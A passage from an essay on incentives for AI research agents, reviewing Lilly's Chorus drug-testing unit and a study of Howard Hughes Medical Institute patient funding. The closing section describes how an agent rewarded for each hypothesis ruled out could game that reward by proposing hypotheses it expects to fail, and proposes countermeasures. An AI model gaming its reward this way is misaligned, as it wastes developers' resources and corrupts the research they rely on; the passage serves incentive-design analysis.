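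Lilly did not assign drugs to Chorus at random, and the psychosis drug had already been worked on for five years before it reached Chorus. More importantly, speed and cost don't show whether the decisions were right. Harvard Business Review estimates that about 20% of drugs pass the early stage, that 70% of those reach the market, and that the late stage costs about ten times as much per drug. If early-stage testing costs 1 unit per drug, testing 100 drugs costs 100 units, and late-stage testing of the 20 that pass costs another 200. The company gets 14 medicines at about 21 units each.

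Suppose the early stage had stopped another 14 drugs that would have succeeded. Sending all 100 straight to the late stage would have cost 1,000 units and produced 28 medicines at about 36 units each. The company with the early stage would report a much lower cost per medicine even though it had lost half of its good drugs. To detect such mistakes, it would have to keep testing a random sample of the drugs that the early stage rejected. A developer could test a random sample of an agent's abandoned hypotheses much more cheaply.

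Chorus also depended on colleagues who had reasons to dislike it. In Vivo's *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* describes Lilly's main research group as sceptical and even anxious about the unit, which was one reason Chorus worked with a venture fund to get more molecules to test. Lilly later set up more units on the same model, so it was presumably satisfied with the results.

Chorus is good evidence that people can do useful research without being rewarded for positive results. It provides little evidence about whether such people learn to choose hypotheses, because the drugs they tested came from others.

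### Howard Hughes investigators and patient funding

Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit research organisation, choose their own problems. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared them with scientists who relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Their opening example shows what can go wrong with ordinary grants. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, on targeting individual genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put most of his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel prize for the work. One success chosen in hindsight is poor evidence about grants in general, so the economists looked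 for a larger comparison.

A typical NIH grant lasted three years and funded a particular project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed investigators for about five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. At each review, investigators submitted only their five most notable papers and a short plan. Those who lost their appointment still received two years of funding while they looked for other support.

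The early review was more lenient in practice. The Institute ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remainder after the second. An investigator's publications during the term predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first. This arrangement gives people time to fail before anyone judges them on what they found, but it is not a result-blind reward, because results eventually matter a great deal.

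Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. For comparison, they used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each scientist's probability *p* of appointment from characteristics such as highly cited papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory. Each prize winner then received a weight proportional to

*p* / (1 − *p*).

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance, which makes the comparison group resemble the investigators. After removing people with no close equivalent in the other group, Azoulay and colleagues had 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. Their preferred method compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which also removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

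By this method, appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 215%. The groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, so a three-year evaluation would have missed the benefit. The investigators also moved into newer subjects, but NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores. The reviewers may have been cautious, or investigators who already had money may have written less careful applications.

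The main objection is that the Institute picks scientists who were about to do exceptional work anyway. Before appointment, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Without weighting, the later gap in such papers was 162%, so selection explains part of it. The weighting can't correct for promise that the selection panel noticed but that is missing from the data.

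Azoulay and colleagues reply that the investigators also failed more often, publishing about a third more "flops" (papers cited less than anything they had written before). That is hard to explain if the Institute merely chose more talented people. But under the same weighting, the investigators' total output rose by about a quarter, so flops per paper rose by only about 4–9%, which could easily be chance. The newer subjects are better evidence that the investigators took more risks.

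The Institute's generous research budgets are another possible explanation, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The study therefore supports the patient funding package as a whole but can't isolate the effect of patience. It also didn't measure honesty. A long evaluation period gives scientists time to take risks, but they still have an incentive to exaggerate because citations tend to favour positive findings.

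### What carries over to research agents

Long evaluation periods, separate decision-makers and rewards for stopping early all recur in these institutions, but none clearly combines all three. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute waits years to judge a scientist, while Chorus tries to judge a drug as quickly as possible. A developer can do both by checking each study promptly and judging an agent's choice of problems over hundreds of studies. Long evaluation periods help agents less than people, because an agent doesn't need to worry about losing its laboratory, but they still average out luck and give slow projects time to succeed.

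When the people running a project have a stake in continuing it, it helps to have someone else decide whether it continues. Harvard Business Review describes an unnamed chemicals company that introduced strict reviews and deadlines, but skilled advocates still produced whatever numbers their projects needed. Its results improved after it recruited different kinds of people for early and late development, although the article gives no figures. The drawback is a loss of expertise. Timmerman Report's *You have chosen poorly* (2023) discusses a company that evaluates each drug separately to avoid bias, and warns that this may undervalue the judgement people gain from years in one field. An AI judge could read the complete records of earlier projects, so it might lose less of this expertise than a human newcomer would.

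Rewards for stopping early are the hardest to copy. An unnamed semiconductor manufacturer in the same Harvard Business Review article also improved its results by rewarding staff for ending doubtful projects quickly on good evidence. But an agent that proposes its own hypotheses could collect such a reward by proposing ones it expects to fail. If it earned 1 point for every hypothesis that an accurate test ruled out, a hypothesis with a 2% chance of being true would earn it 0.98 points on average, and one with a 30% chance only 0.70. Chorus did not have this problem because Lilly chose the molecules. A developer could likewise reserve the reward for agents that test other agents' hypotheses, or give the same reward for any conclusive answer and use the selection reward to favour hypotheses that succeed.
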